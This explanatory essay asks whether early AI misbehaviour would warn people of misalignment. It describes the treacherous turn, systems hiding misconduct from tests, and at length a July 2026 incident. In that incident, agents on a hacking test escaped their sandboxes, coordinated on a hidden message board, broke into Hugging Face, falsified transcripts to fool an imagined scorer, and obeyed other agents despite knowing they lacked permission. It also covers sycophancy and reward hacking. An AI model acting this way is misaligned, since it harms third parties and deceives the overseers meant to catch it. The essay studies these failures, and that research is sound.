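In 2020, the researcher Ben Garfinkel offered an optimistic view: if progress is gradual, people should see signs of the problem well before it becomes catastrophic, and they presumably won't continue with systems that keep failing in horrible and confusing ways. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, quotes this and partly agrees, because weak systems are easier to correct and more likely to misbehave where people can catch them. If early agents lie, break out of containment or take resources without permission, that is important evidence about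 the methods used to train them, and Carlsmith would prefer to get it as early as possible.

But he expects such failures to become rarer as systems become more capable, even if alignment methods have not improved. A more capable system can better predict what people want to see and which bids for power they would detect. People may then conclude that developers have fixed the old problems, or that those problems came only from a lack of intelligence.

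A year without alarming behavior can be misleading evidence that an AI system is safe. Suppose a weak misaligned system has an 80% chance of doing something visibly alarming in a year, and a safe one has a 10% chance of appearing to. A quiet year then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22, so an observer who started with a 10% probability that the system is misaligned should lower it to about 2.4% after one quiet year and about 0.5% after two. But if misaligned systems have learned to hide, and look alarming no more often than safe ones, quiet years are not evidence either way and the observer should stay at 10%. An observer who kept using the old ratio would become more confident that the system is safe without good reason.

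One reply is that researchers don't have to wait for failures to happen. Carlsmith himself suggests that they may put a lot of effort into provoking bad behaviour in contained settings, where a misaligned system might take bait it would ignore elsewhere. That restores some of the lost information, as long as the system can't tell the bait from a real opportunity. Capable systems also still fail in ways people notice, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, so a system that can break into computers evidently can't always avoid discovery.

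The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a more extreme version of the problem in *Superintelligence* (2014), which he called the treacherous turn. A misaligned AI cooperates while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down or change it, and turns on them once it is strong enough to win. It can behave well in the meantime without caring about people, as long as it understands this risk.

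Bostrom's scenario includes many early physical harms. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a military drone fires on civilians. Investigators blame the AI's poor judgement, and engineers build smarter systems that make fewer mistakes. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. This conclusion is correct for trucks and drones but disastrous when people apply it to a system smart enough to wait before acting on harmful goals.

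If safe and treacherous systems would both behave well, then by Bayes' rule good behaviour is almost no evidence for or against a treacherous turn, because its likelihood ratio is about 1. The case for concern has to rest on other evidence, such as what researchers know about training or can find inside the model.

Carlsmith thinks AI systems might go through an early period of clumsy, obvious misbehaviour, much as a child usually tells some bad lies before learning to tell good ones. But he warns that this period could be short or might never happen. The understanding a system needs to recognise the use of money and power may be much the same as what it needs to recognise the consequences of getting caught.

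### Weak systems and quick repairs

In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares take the argument further. They, like Kokotajlo, expect the most dangerous systems to be too clever to fail visibly, so any AI that does fail visibly will almost necessarily be much weaker. They also reject the idea that damage grows smoothly with ability, writing that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. This reverses the first way the small trial in the toy calculation could mislead people, because the trial may do almost no damage and still be little evidence of what happens at full scale.

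Weak systems can be good evidence about strong ones if developers build both in the same way. When a training method produces a weak model that lies to its supervisors, the failure is evidence about the method, which developers may be about to use on a stronger model. This evidence is weaker the more the two training processes differ, or if scale alone changes what a model learns.

Yudkowsky and Soares have a separate objection to the comparison with air crashes. NASA's engineers understood every component of their spacecraft, so they could trace a failure to a wire. They argue that when an AI model does something strange, its developer retrains it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what went wrong inside. They compare AI developers to alchemists who see their colleagues go mad but don't know that mercury is poisoning them. Their example is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots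 to flatter and agree with users, which was still a problem in August 2025 after months of attempts to fix it.

Carlsmith explains how such a repair can make things worse. If developers penalise a system for lying, they may teach it not to lie, or only not to tell lies they would detect. Either lesson reduces the number of lies developers see. The system might even learn from the training which lies are detectable.

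The comparison with alchemists is a bit unfair, because people can learn a lot from failures without understanding the mechanism. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain. AI developers can repeat an incident thousands of times, changing one condition at a time. They can also keep some tests out of training and check whether a repair works on those. These methods are a good way to learn about ordinary bugs, but they are a weaker defence against a system that recognises tests because, unlike aspirin, it may behave differently during a trial.

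### How alike the systems are

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued in 2020 that the first very capable AI systems will probably resemble one another. Training a model costs far more than running a copy, so companies will deploy many copies of a few models, and competitors will imitate methods that work. If that is right, the systems in use at any one time will be either mostly aligned or mostly misaligned.

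A single incident is more informative when AI systems are similar. If one copy of a model conceals its intentions, people have reason to suspect all the other copies, much as a cracked part in one aircraft can lead an airline to ground every aircraft of that type. The developer can also withdraw or retrain all the copies at once.

A revealing mistake is less likely, however, if the systems are copies of one another. In the earlier example, each of the 1,000 scheming systems made its own error in estimating when it could win, so the most overconfident one would act years too soon. If all 1,000 were copies with the same error, they would in effect share one estimate, with about a 50% chance that it was late enough for the first attempt to succeed. Hubinger expected that, by default, deceptive systems would give no warning shot.

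A partial reply is that identical copies have different experiences, because they work for different users on different tasks, and some will have misleading information about their chances. One fairly optimistic critic of Hubinger's view expected a good deal of warning as long as abilities didn't jump suddenly and nobody had already solved the problem. The critic gave a 90% chance to moderate incidents, such as an AI embezzling money, and a 60% chance to major ones, such as an AI secretly planning and carrying out the bombing of a building. A failed attempt to take over the world would be the most convincing evidence, but the critic gave it only a 20% chance.

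### Two ways to read a near miss

Gwern's complaint that "warning shot" is a conclusion, not an observation, applies most directly to near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* points out that people can respond to a near miss by taking the danger seriously or by noting that nothing bad happened. For example, some people cite the nuclear near misses of the Cold War as proof that the world was lucky, while others cite them as proof that the safeguards worked.

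Early AI misbehaviour is especially easy to dismiss because it tends to look incompetent. "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, threatened users with things it plainly couldn't do, and many people found this funny. Gwern compares Sydney to a small child who coldly threatens to kill an adult. Adults laugh because they know that nearly all children grow up to be decent people, but nobody has comparable experience of how AI systems develop.

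By Bayes' rule, a run of near misses without a disaster is evidence that such near misses rarely turn into disasters, provided the danger stays the same from one to the next. Suppose a kind of near miss turns into a disaster either one time in three or one time in a hundred. Ten near misses without a disaster have a probability of about 1.7% at the first rate and 90% at the second, so they favour the lower rate by a factor of about 52. With AI the danger doesn't stay the same, because the system involved in the tenth near miss may be far more capable than the one involved in the first.

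Hindsight can exaggerate how much an early warning revealed. Gwern notes that investigators of industrial accidents always seem to find a long list of earlier warnings that people ignored. An inspector might find a similar list at a plant that never exploded. A warning sign is informative only insofar as it is more common before disasters than at other times, and investigators who study only disasters can't measure that difference.

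A regulator or laboratory can reduce the circularity by writing down, before an incident happens, how likely it would be if systems were misaligned and how likely if they weren't, and then comparing what happened with those estimates. The sceptics and worriers of 2023 did something close to this. Their experience also shows that the wording has to be precise. Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that when a question asked whether an AI would "resist being shut down", worried participants pictured a system defying powerful governments, while sceptics pictured something that met the definition only on a technicality.

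## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The fullest test of these ideas so far is an incident at OpenAI. AI agents taking a hacking test left their sandboxes, coordinated with one another and broke into Hugging Face. On August 26, OpenAI and a team of outside investigators each published a long report on the incident. The reports show what the agents did and much of what they wrote to themselves and each other while doing it.

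The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software and one known weakness in it. The agent has to use that weakness to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without some of its usual safeguards because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a package server inside OpenAI's network, and they used this server to reach the internet.

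### From the first note to the admission

The first signs appeared during training, about two months before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, on May 8 an agent that couldn't open the files it needed tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed. On May 12 another agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. The next day, agents began finding such notes and adding their own, and the server became an improvised message board. By May 26 some agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the board. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around then.

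On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents sent the server so much traffic that it crashed. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board. OpenAI discovered that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the server. It rebuilt the server, which incidentally erased the messages, and resumed testing on July 7.

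The people best placed to recognise an early warning had one in late May and another in late June, two weeks before the break-in, but the tests continued. This is a problem for the optimistic view that early warnings will lead people to act.

On July 8 a new set of agents built a new message board and reached the internet again. Two days later one of them found and shared working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online. Between July 11 and 13 the agents combined stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers and spread through its internal systems. They copied four private code repositories. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 UTC on July 12, and nobody has publicly explained why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

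Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out an intrusion from start to finish. The company found no tampering with its public models or data. It used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events, but still didn't know which model the attacker had used. It thought this might have been a commercial model with its restrictions bypassed, or an open model that never had any.

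Although the victim had a detailed record of the attack, it could not tell whether the cause was misalignment or misuse. Only OpenAI's records could show that no person had ordered the attack. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the public would probably have taken the incident for an unusually automated crime, and such a crime provides almost no evidence about what AI systems are trying to do.

OpenAI didn't know at first that its models were responsible either. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached its data. The alert that led OpenAI to find out came on July 19, when agents gained administrator access to one of its computing clusters. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, these agents had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack but had found keys that the earlier group left behind. The next day OpenAI's investigators found Hugging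 Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted that its models had carried out the attack.

### The outside investigation

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. These 1,200 sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The others were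 copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

The investigators had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' chains of thought (the working notes a model writes before it acts). To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Most transcripts had small gaps, so together the transcripts contained slightly more than 90% of that activity.

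But many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Three investigators could not read them in six days, so they had to let GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to catch, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice it lying, but they say they might not have been able to tell. The broad facts, such as the existence of the board and the number of agents on it, are much more reliable than the judgements about motive.

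OpenAI also set limits on the investigation. It chose the period covered, June 26 to July 13, and could remove any non-public information from the report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public one. The investigators couldn't question the main model. Their remit excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They state, however, that the report discloses any removal of information important to their conclusions.

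Wijk and colleagues also admit they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in again, and that this affected some of their decisions while drafting, though they stand by their findings. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* praised the work but argued that the investigators' future access depends entirely on OpenAI's goodwill. The commenter wanted a neutral body with access like that of the NTSB, which investigates air crashes in the United States.

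That complaint seems right about the arrangement, but the investigators contradicted OpenAI, their host, on an important point. OpenAI had said in July that its models broke into Hugging Face to get test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents had a different main goal.

### Four patterns

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns of misaligned behaviour behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

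The agents could have got full marks without attacking Hugging Face. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they only had to submit it. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts to see whether they had used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents spent days looking for ways to deceive this nonexistent scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how it worked. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 were interested in the scorer. Most were also looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts, but finding these was the main motive for only about 30%.

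OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training. For example, it asked one agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but the agent broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it. Training rewarded the result, which made similar cheating more likely.

Persistence helps explain which agents got involved. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, some of which are probably impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to end up on the board. Agents had few reasons to stop, since they had no good way to report that a task was broken.

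OpenAI trains its models to work in teams on some tasks, using an official communication tool. It believes this habit carried over to tasks the agents should have done alone. The agents became fairly good at coordinating. One assigned hundreds of tasks to others. Agents invented personal mailboxes and rules for asking each other to wait, and they began signing messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. But they also got in each other's way, ignored requests to pause, and blamed one another for overwriting files.

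The fourth pattern is the strangest. One agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems wrote that it "should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Others ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, because the results might help the rest. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, thought this selflessness made the agents a frightening opponent. (Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

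Wanting a good score for oneself can't fully explain such sacrifices. Many of the agents that volunteered believed they had already failed, so they had little to lose by helping, but several had plenty of time left and gave it up after others pressured them.

### What the agents were after

The intrusion was misalignment in the sense of pursuing ends that developers and users did not intend. OpenAI had told the agents to use a specified weakness in one piece of software, and many of them understood that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A few refused to take part. Another stopped a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulation. But Wijk and colleagues found that such doubts seldom changed what the agents did. On July 11, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined the attack.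 Across all the transcripts, between three and six agents considered telling a human about the misconduct, but none did.

It is harder to say whether the agents were *seriously* misaligned, in the sense of pursuing such ends even when people tried to stop them. There is no sign that they sought power for its own sake, though many collected credentials and access with no particular use planned, in case these helped the group later. When Hugging Face cut off their access, the surviving agents whose notes are public mostly waited or reported that a password no longer worked. At least one assumed that the service was overloaded, so it may not have recognized that anyone was trying to stop it.

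The agents tried to conceal what they were doing. At least 20% showed interest in falsifying their own transcripts, and about 7% managed it on a small scale by making one command look like another. In their notes, they almost always gave the imaginary scorer as the reason. Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about how to hide from people, though a technique that fools a scorer would also mislead a person reading the same transcript. This evidence is stronger than the ambiguous escape in the earlier example, which had a likelihood ratio of 2, but weaker than clear concealed intent, which had a ratio of 20. A ratio of 5 would raise a 1% probability of serious misalignment to about 5%, and a 10% probability to about 36%.

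OpenAI later repeated part of the experiment under different conditions, as digital incidents are supposed to allow. Giving models ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This result fits reward hacking better than a fixed determination to break out. It is only partly reassuring, because the original instructions had already warned the agents that other methods would fail the test, and the warning only led them to look for ways to hide those methods.

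The 700 agents also aren't 700 independent pieces of evidence, because nearly all were copies of one model and they were reading each other's messages. The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol and a third model, which broke into OpenAI's cluster on July 19, adds some evidence, but one company made all three models, probably with similar methods.

### Warning, weak security or hype

OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot", meaning evidence that without proper safeguards, capable agents can get around technical controls, work together through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. The incident fits the definition used here fairly well, because nobody died, it gives strong reason to expect worse events, and there is at least some time to act.

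Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, went much further. In the reward hacks known six months earlier, a single agent might edit a test or open an answer file. Cotra felt that this incident was more than halfway from those hacks to a full AI takeover. Cotra thought another jump of the same size could lead agents to set up a hidden and lasting operation inside an AI company. The agents might then recruit newer models and disable the systems meant to catch them, while the company and eventually governments came to depend on them. Cotra expects agents to be capable of setting up the hidden operation within about six months of the report.

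The 50% is an impression, since nobody has a scale for distance to a takeover. The remaining half includes the hardest parts, such as deceiving people for months and gaining control of armed force, which no agent attempted in July. Cotra's argument about the record the agents left is stronger. The agents wrote down nearly everything because they were thinking about a scorer, not investigators. A group trying to fool people might leave much less evidence, so a later and more dangerous incident could be less useful as a warning.

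Others thought the talk of rogue AI was misplaced. Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue*, observes that systems taking ExploitGym are designed to get around internet restrictions and hack servers, and blames OpenAI for being sloppy. Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the agent wasn't really running amok. The August reports make this view harder to accept in full, because they show that many of the agents, though their task was to hack, knew they were hacking the wrong company.

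Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who once worked for OpenAI as a contractor, argues in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering would have prevented the incident. Khlaaf adds that attributing intent to the models is convenient for OpenAI because it excuses the company and makes its products look powerful. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports Khlaaf's further point that a sandbox connected to a package server was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants, by contrast, often cut critical systems off from the internet altogether.

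Much of what OpenAI has since published supports Khlaaf. The on-call staff let the run of June 27 continue. OpenAI also had a monitoring system that reads agents' reasoning, but it wasn't running that system on these tests. OpenAI later calculated that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Because OpenAI hadn't tried very hard to contain its agents, the incident is weak evidence that nobody can contain such agents. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, also speaking to Booth, agreed that companies should improve their containment but thought they should also prepare for a time when even the best practices aren't good enough.

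The intrusion revealed a problem with the agents' behavior as well as with security. Weak security explains how the agents got out, but not why they attacked another company while noting that they had no permission, or why so few of them refused.

Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, accuses OpenAI of turning an apology into an advertisement. Klonick argues that by describing models so capable that they fought their way out, the company drew attention away from the fact that "someone left the door open", shortly before an expected public offering. Klonick, a law professor, worries that this account leads legislators to regulate an unstoppable machine instead of a careless company. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* replies to the charge of hype that a company would hardly invent an incident that made it pause training. But Klonick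 never claimed that OpenAI invented the incident, only that it chose a flattering description. That criticism holds up better against the August reports than Klonick's suggestion that the evidence shows merely an ordinary firm cutting corners, which Klonick made a month before the agents' reasoning was public.

The economist Tyler Cowen found the small amount of damage somewhat reassuring. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that a patient whose first symptom of cancer is a mild cough shouldn't conclude that cancer is mild. Alexander's argument seems stronger, since the agents had enough access to do far more harm but had no use for it. Because the limited damage reflects these agents' goals, it is very little evidence of how much damage other agents could do.

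### Other escapes

Similar incidents had already happened on a smaller scale. Booth recounts that in April Anthropic disclosed unauthorized access by its model Mythos, which it discovered when a researcher eating lunch in a park received an email from the model. On July 20, the day before it admitted to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI revealed that it had shut down a different internal system that had escaped its sandbox. An OpenAI employee told Booth anonymously that the Hugging Face attack felt like a big warning shot from the outside, but that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while.

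METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. If so, the July intrusion was an extreme case of a common kind of behaviour, and OpenAI's mistakes explain its size better than why it happened. On September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the intrusion and the wider pattern. METR has published the testimony.

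Outsiders can't tell how common such escapes are, because they mostly learn of them when a company chooses to disclose them. Platformer notes that OpenAI didn't have to release as much detail as it did about the Hugging Face intrusion. According to *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, OpenAI had decided not to disclose an earlier episode, the "Wiki Incident", which was a prequel to the hack.

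## What fraud, fake images and persuasive chatbots have shown

An AI company can't hide harm to its customers or the public as easily as it can hide an agent's escape inside its own network. Social harms should therefore be some of the optimists' best evidence. AI-assisted fraud, sexual fake images and persuasive chatbots have been around long enough for us to see what each revealed about the systems involved and how governments responded.

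### Fraud

AI takes over the parts of a fraud that used to need staff or acting skill. A chat model can keep up thousands of personal conversations for weeks while the victims come to trust it. Voice cloning can imitate a relative in trouble or an executive ordering a payment.

The best-known case dates from early 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with what appeared to be its chief financial officer and other colleagues, but were deepfakes. The employee was suspicious at first but went on to send the fraudsters $25.6 million in 15 transfers (Fortune, 2024). Police had made no arrests when Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported the theft that February. Companies often tell staff to check a strange request by speaking to the person who made it, but here the conversation was part of the fraud.

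The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) gave AI its own section for the first time in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a trade-press account. Some of the totals below come from an IC3 brochure.

| Kind of crime | AI-related losses | All losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7.3% |
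| Business email compromise | over $30 million | $3.0 billion | about 1% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $19 million | $929 million | 2% |
| Employment fraud | about $13 million | $363 million | 3.6% |
| All internet crime | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4.3% |

These figures are probably too low, because they include only cases where the victim noticed and mentioned the AI. Arup alone lost almost as much as the FBI attributed to AI in a year of American business email fraud. Many victims also report nothing. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimates that all scams cost American adults $68 billion in 2025, more than four times the losses in complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). If AI-related fraud were underreported to the same degree, it would have cost about $3.6 billion. But a victim who spots a deepfake can't know whether the fraud would have worked without it.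 The FBI also has only one year of figures, so they can't show a trend.

All of this is misuse, so even losses a hundred times larger would be almost no evidence of misalignment.

The clearest American rule on AI voices came from an attempt to interfere with an election. In January 2024, robocalls imitating President Biden told people not to vote in New Hampshire's Democratic primary. On February 8, eighteen days after the calls, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) that a 1991 law on "artificial or prerecorded" voices covers AI-generated voices. The agency had a head start because it had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls the previous November, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

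*FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), a client note from the law firm Wiley, explains that calls with AI-generated voices are still legal after the ruling, subject to the restrictions that already applied to recorded voices. Many headlines nonetheless called the ruling a ban. The FCC later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million, though a New Hampshire jury acquitted the consultant of criminal charges.

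The ruling would have done nothing about Arup's video call. Fraud was already a crime, and much of the official response to AI-assisted fraud has been ordinary police work. In 2025 the FBI warned 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment scams, 78% of whom did not know they were being scammed. It estimates that the warnings saved them $225.8 million. Such work can greatly reduce the harm without anyone learning anything about AI.

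### Sexual fake images

An image model can turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude image of them. In October 2023, a pupil at a Texas high school made such images of several classmates and spread them. One of the classmates, Elliston Berry, then 14, campaigned with her mother for a federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Only two members of the House of Representatives voted against it, and it became law on May 19, 2025.

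The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are authentic or synthetic (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). Websites and apps that host users' content had a year, until May 19, 2026, to set up a way for people to request removal. Since then, they have had to take down an image and its known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the FTC (2026), which enforces the removal requirement. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation.

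A much larger episode took place before the removal duty began. Around the new year, users of the social network X discovered that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs on request. According to reports summarized by the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026), Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in less than two weeks, or more than 140 a minute, and thousands of them appeared to show minors.

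Regulators reacted quickly. The British regulator Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation on January 12, and by January 15 X said it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from making such images. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the Paris prosecutor opened an inquiry, according to The Record. On January 26 the European Commission began its own investigation under the EU's Digital Services Act, which obliges X to assess and reduce "systemic" risks from its services (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*). The Commission also widened an older investigation into how X recommends posts, because X had said it would let Grok's AI choose what users see (AP, *European Union opens investigation into Musk's AI chatbot Grok over sexual deepfakes*).

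Grok did what its users asked, so this too was misuse. It showed how little X and Grok's developer, xAI, had done to prevent an obvious abuse, but not whether Grok had aims of its own.

The American law mostly doesn't regulate the making of these images. It applies to people who publish them and platforms that host them, and its removal process starts only after a victim has found an image and complained. The law could still influence how companies build their models. If the removal duty had been in force and X had ignored requests to remove 1% of those 3 million images, the maximum penalty would have been about $1.6 billion, counting each refusal as one violation. A company facing that penalty might decide it was cheaper to stop its model from making the images, but only if victims complained and the FTC pursued the cases.

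### What the persuasion experiments measured

Persuasion is harder to regulate than fraud because much of it is legitimate. On December 4, 2025, *Science* and *Nature* published large experiments on how well chatbots persuade people.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reported the *Science* experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They recruited 76,977 British adults and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that was trying to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average test condition, opinion moved about 9 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

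Training chatbots to persuade had more effect than using larger models or tailoring arguments to personal data, the two sources of danger many people had feared. Ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points, and personalization never added more than 1. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign or a criminal group could do the same without a large developer's help, so controls on the biggest models would not prevent it.

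Of the instructions tested, telling the chatbot to use plenty of facts and evidence was the most persuasive. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. But it also made the chatbot less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under the factual instruction, compared with 78% under the others. In the conditions the researchers identified as most persuasive, which shifted opinion by an estimated 15.9 points, conversations averaged 22.1 checkable claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16%. That works out to about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation in the most persuasive conditions, compared with 0.9 overall.

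The inaccuracies don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When told to use made-up information, one model made more inaccurate claims but was no more convincing. David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* and *Nature* experiments, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a chatbot asked for a very large number of facts eventually runs out of good ones.

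The *Nature* experiments used chatbots that argued for real candidates. In the American experiment, held before the 2024 election, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the shift in participants' views at about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of it remained a month later. In Canada and Poland, people who opposed a chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points toward that candidate. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

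Vargiu and Nai contrast these results with political advertising, which they say realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The comparison makes chatbots look a little more powerful than they are. Someone who moves from 20 to 23 on a scale of support for Trump would still vote for Harris, and Science News reports that the American conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the participants also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Outside an experiment, they might never have started the conversation, or might have heard the other side soon afterwards.

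Two follow-up papers from 2026 answer some of these doubts. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured actions as well as opinions. They asked British adults to sign real petitions and counted only those who submitted their names and email addresses on a separate website. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with a chatbot raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. The chatbots that changed opinions most weren't the ones that collected the most signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A safety test that measures only opinions could therefore miss a system that is good at getting sympathetic people to act, which is the ability an AI would need if it relied on people to act for it.

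The other paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with experts, including 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but AI still moved opinion 4.6 points more than they did. The amount of text AI produced seems to explain most of this gap. A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children, so this ability would be useful to anyone who wants an AI to bring in income.

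Because the researchers had told the models to persuade, their success is evidence of ability, not of misalignment. The loss of accuracy is different, because nobody had asked for inaccurate claims and the *Nature* chatbots had instructions to stick to facts. In the *Science* experiments, choosing replies only for their persuasiveness also cut the open models' share of accurate claims by about 2 percentage points. This small effect is a measured example of optimizing for one goal and getting an unintended result.

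Vargiu and Nai want regulators to look at how companies train and optimize persuasive systems, not just at the systems' output. The EU had partly done this before the experiments were published. Since February 2025, its AI Act has banned certain manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. Under a voluntary code published that July, developers of the most capable models should assess the risk of "harmful manipulation". The United States has no comparable federal law.

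### The chatbot that learned to please

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The chatbot flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's fullest explanation is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, developers score a model's answers, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several signals, such as correctness and safety. For this update, OpenAI added another based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like agreement, so the new signal favored agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier post,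 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off. But OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company released it. The user trials relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped distort the training, so a model that had learned to win approval was almost certain to do well in them.

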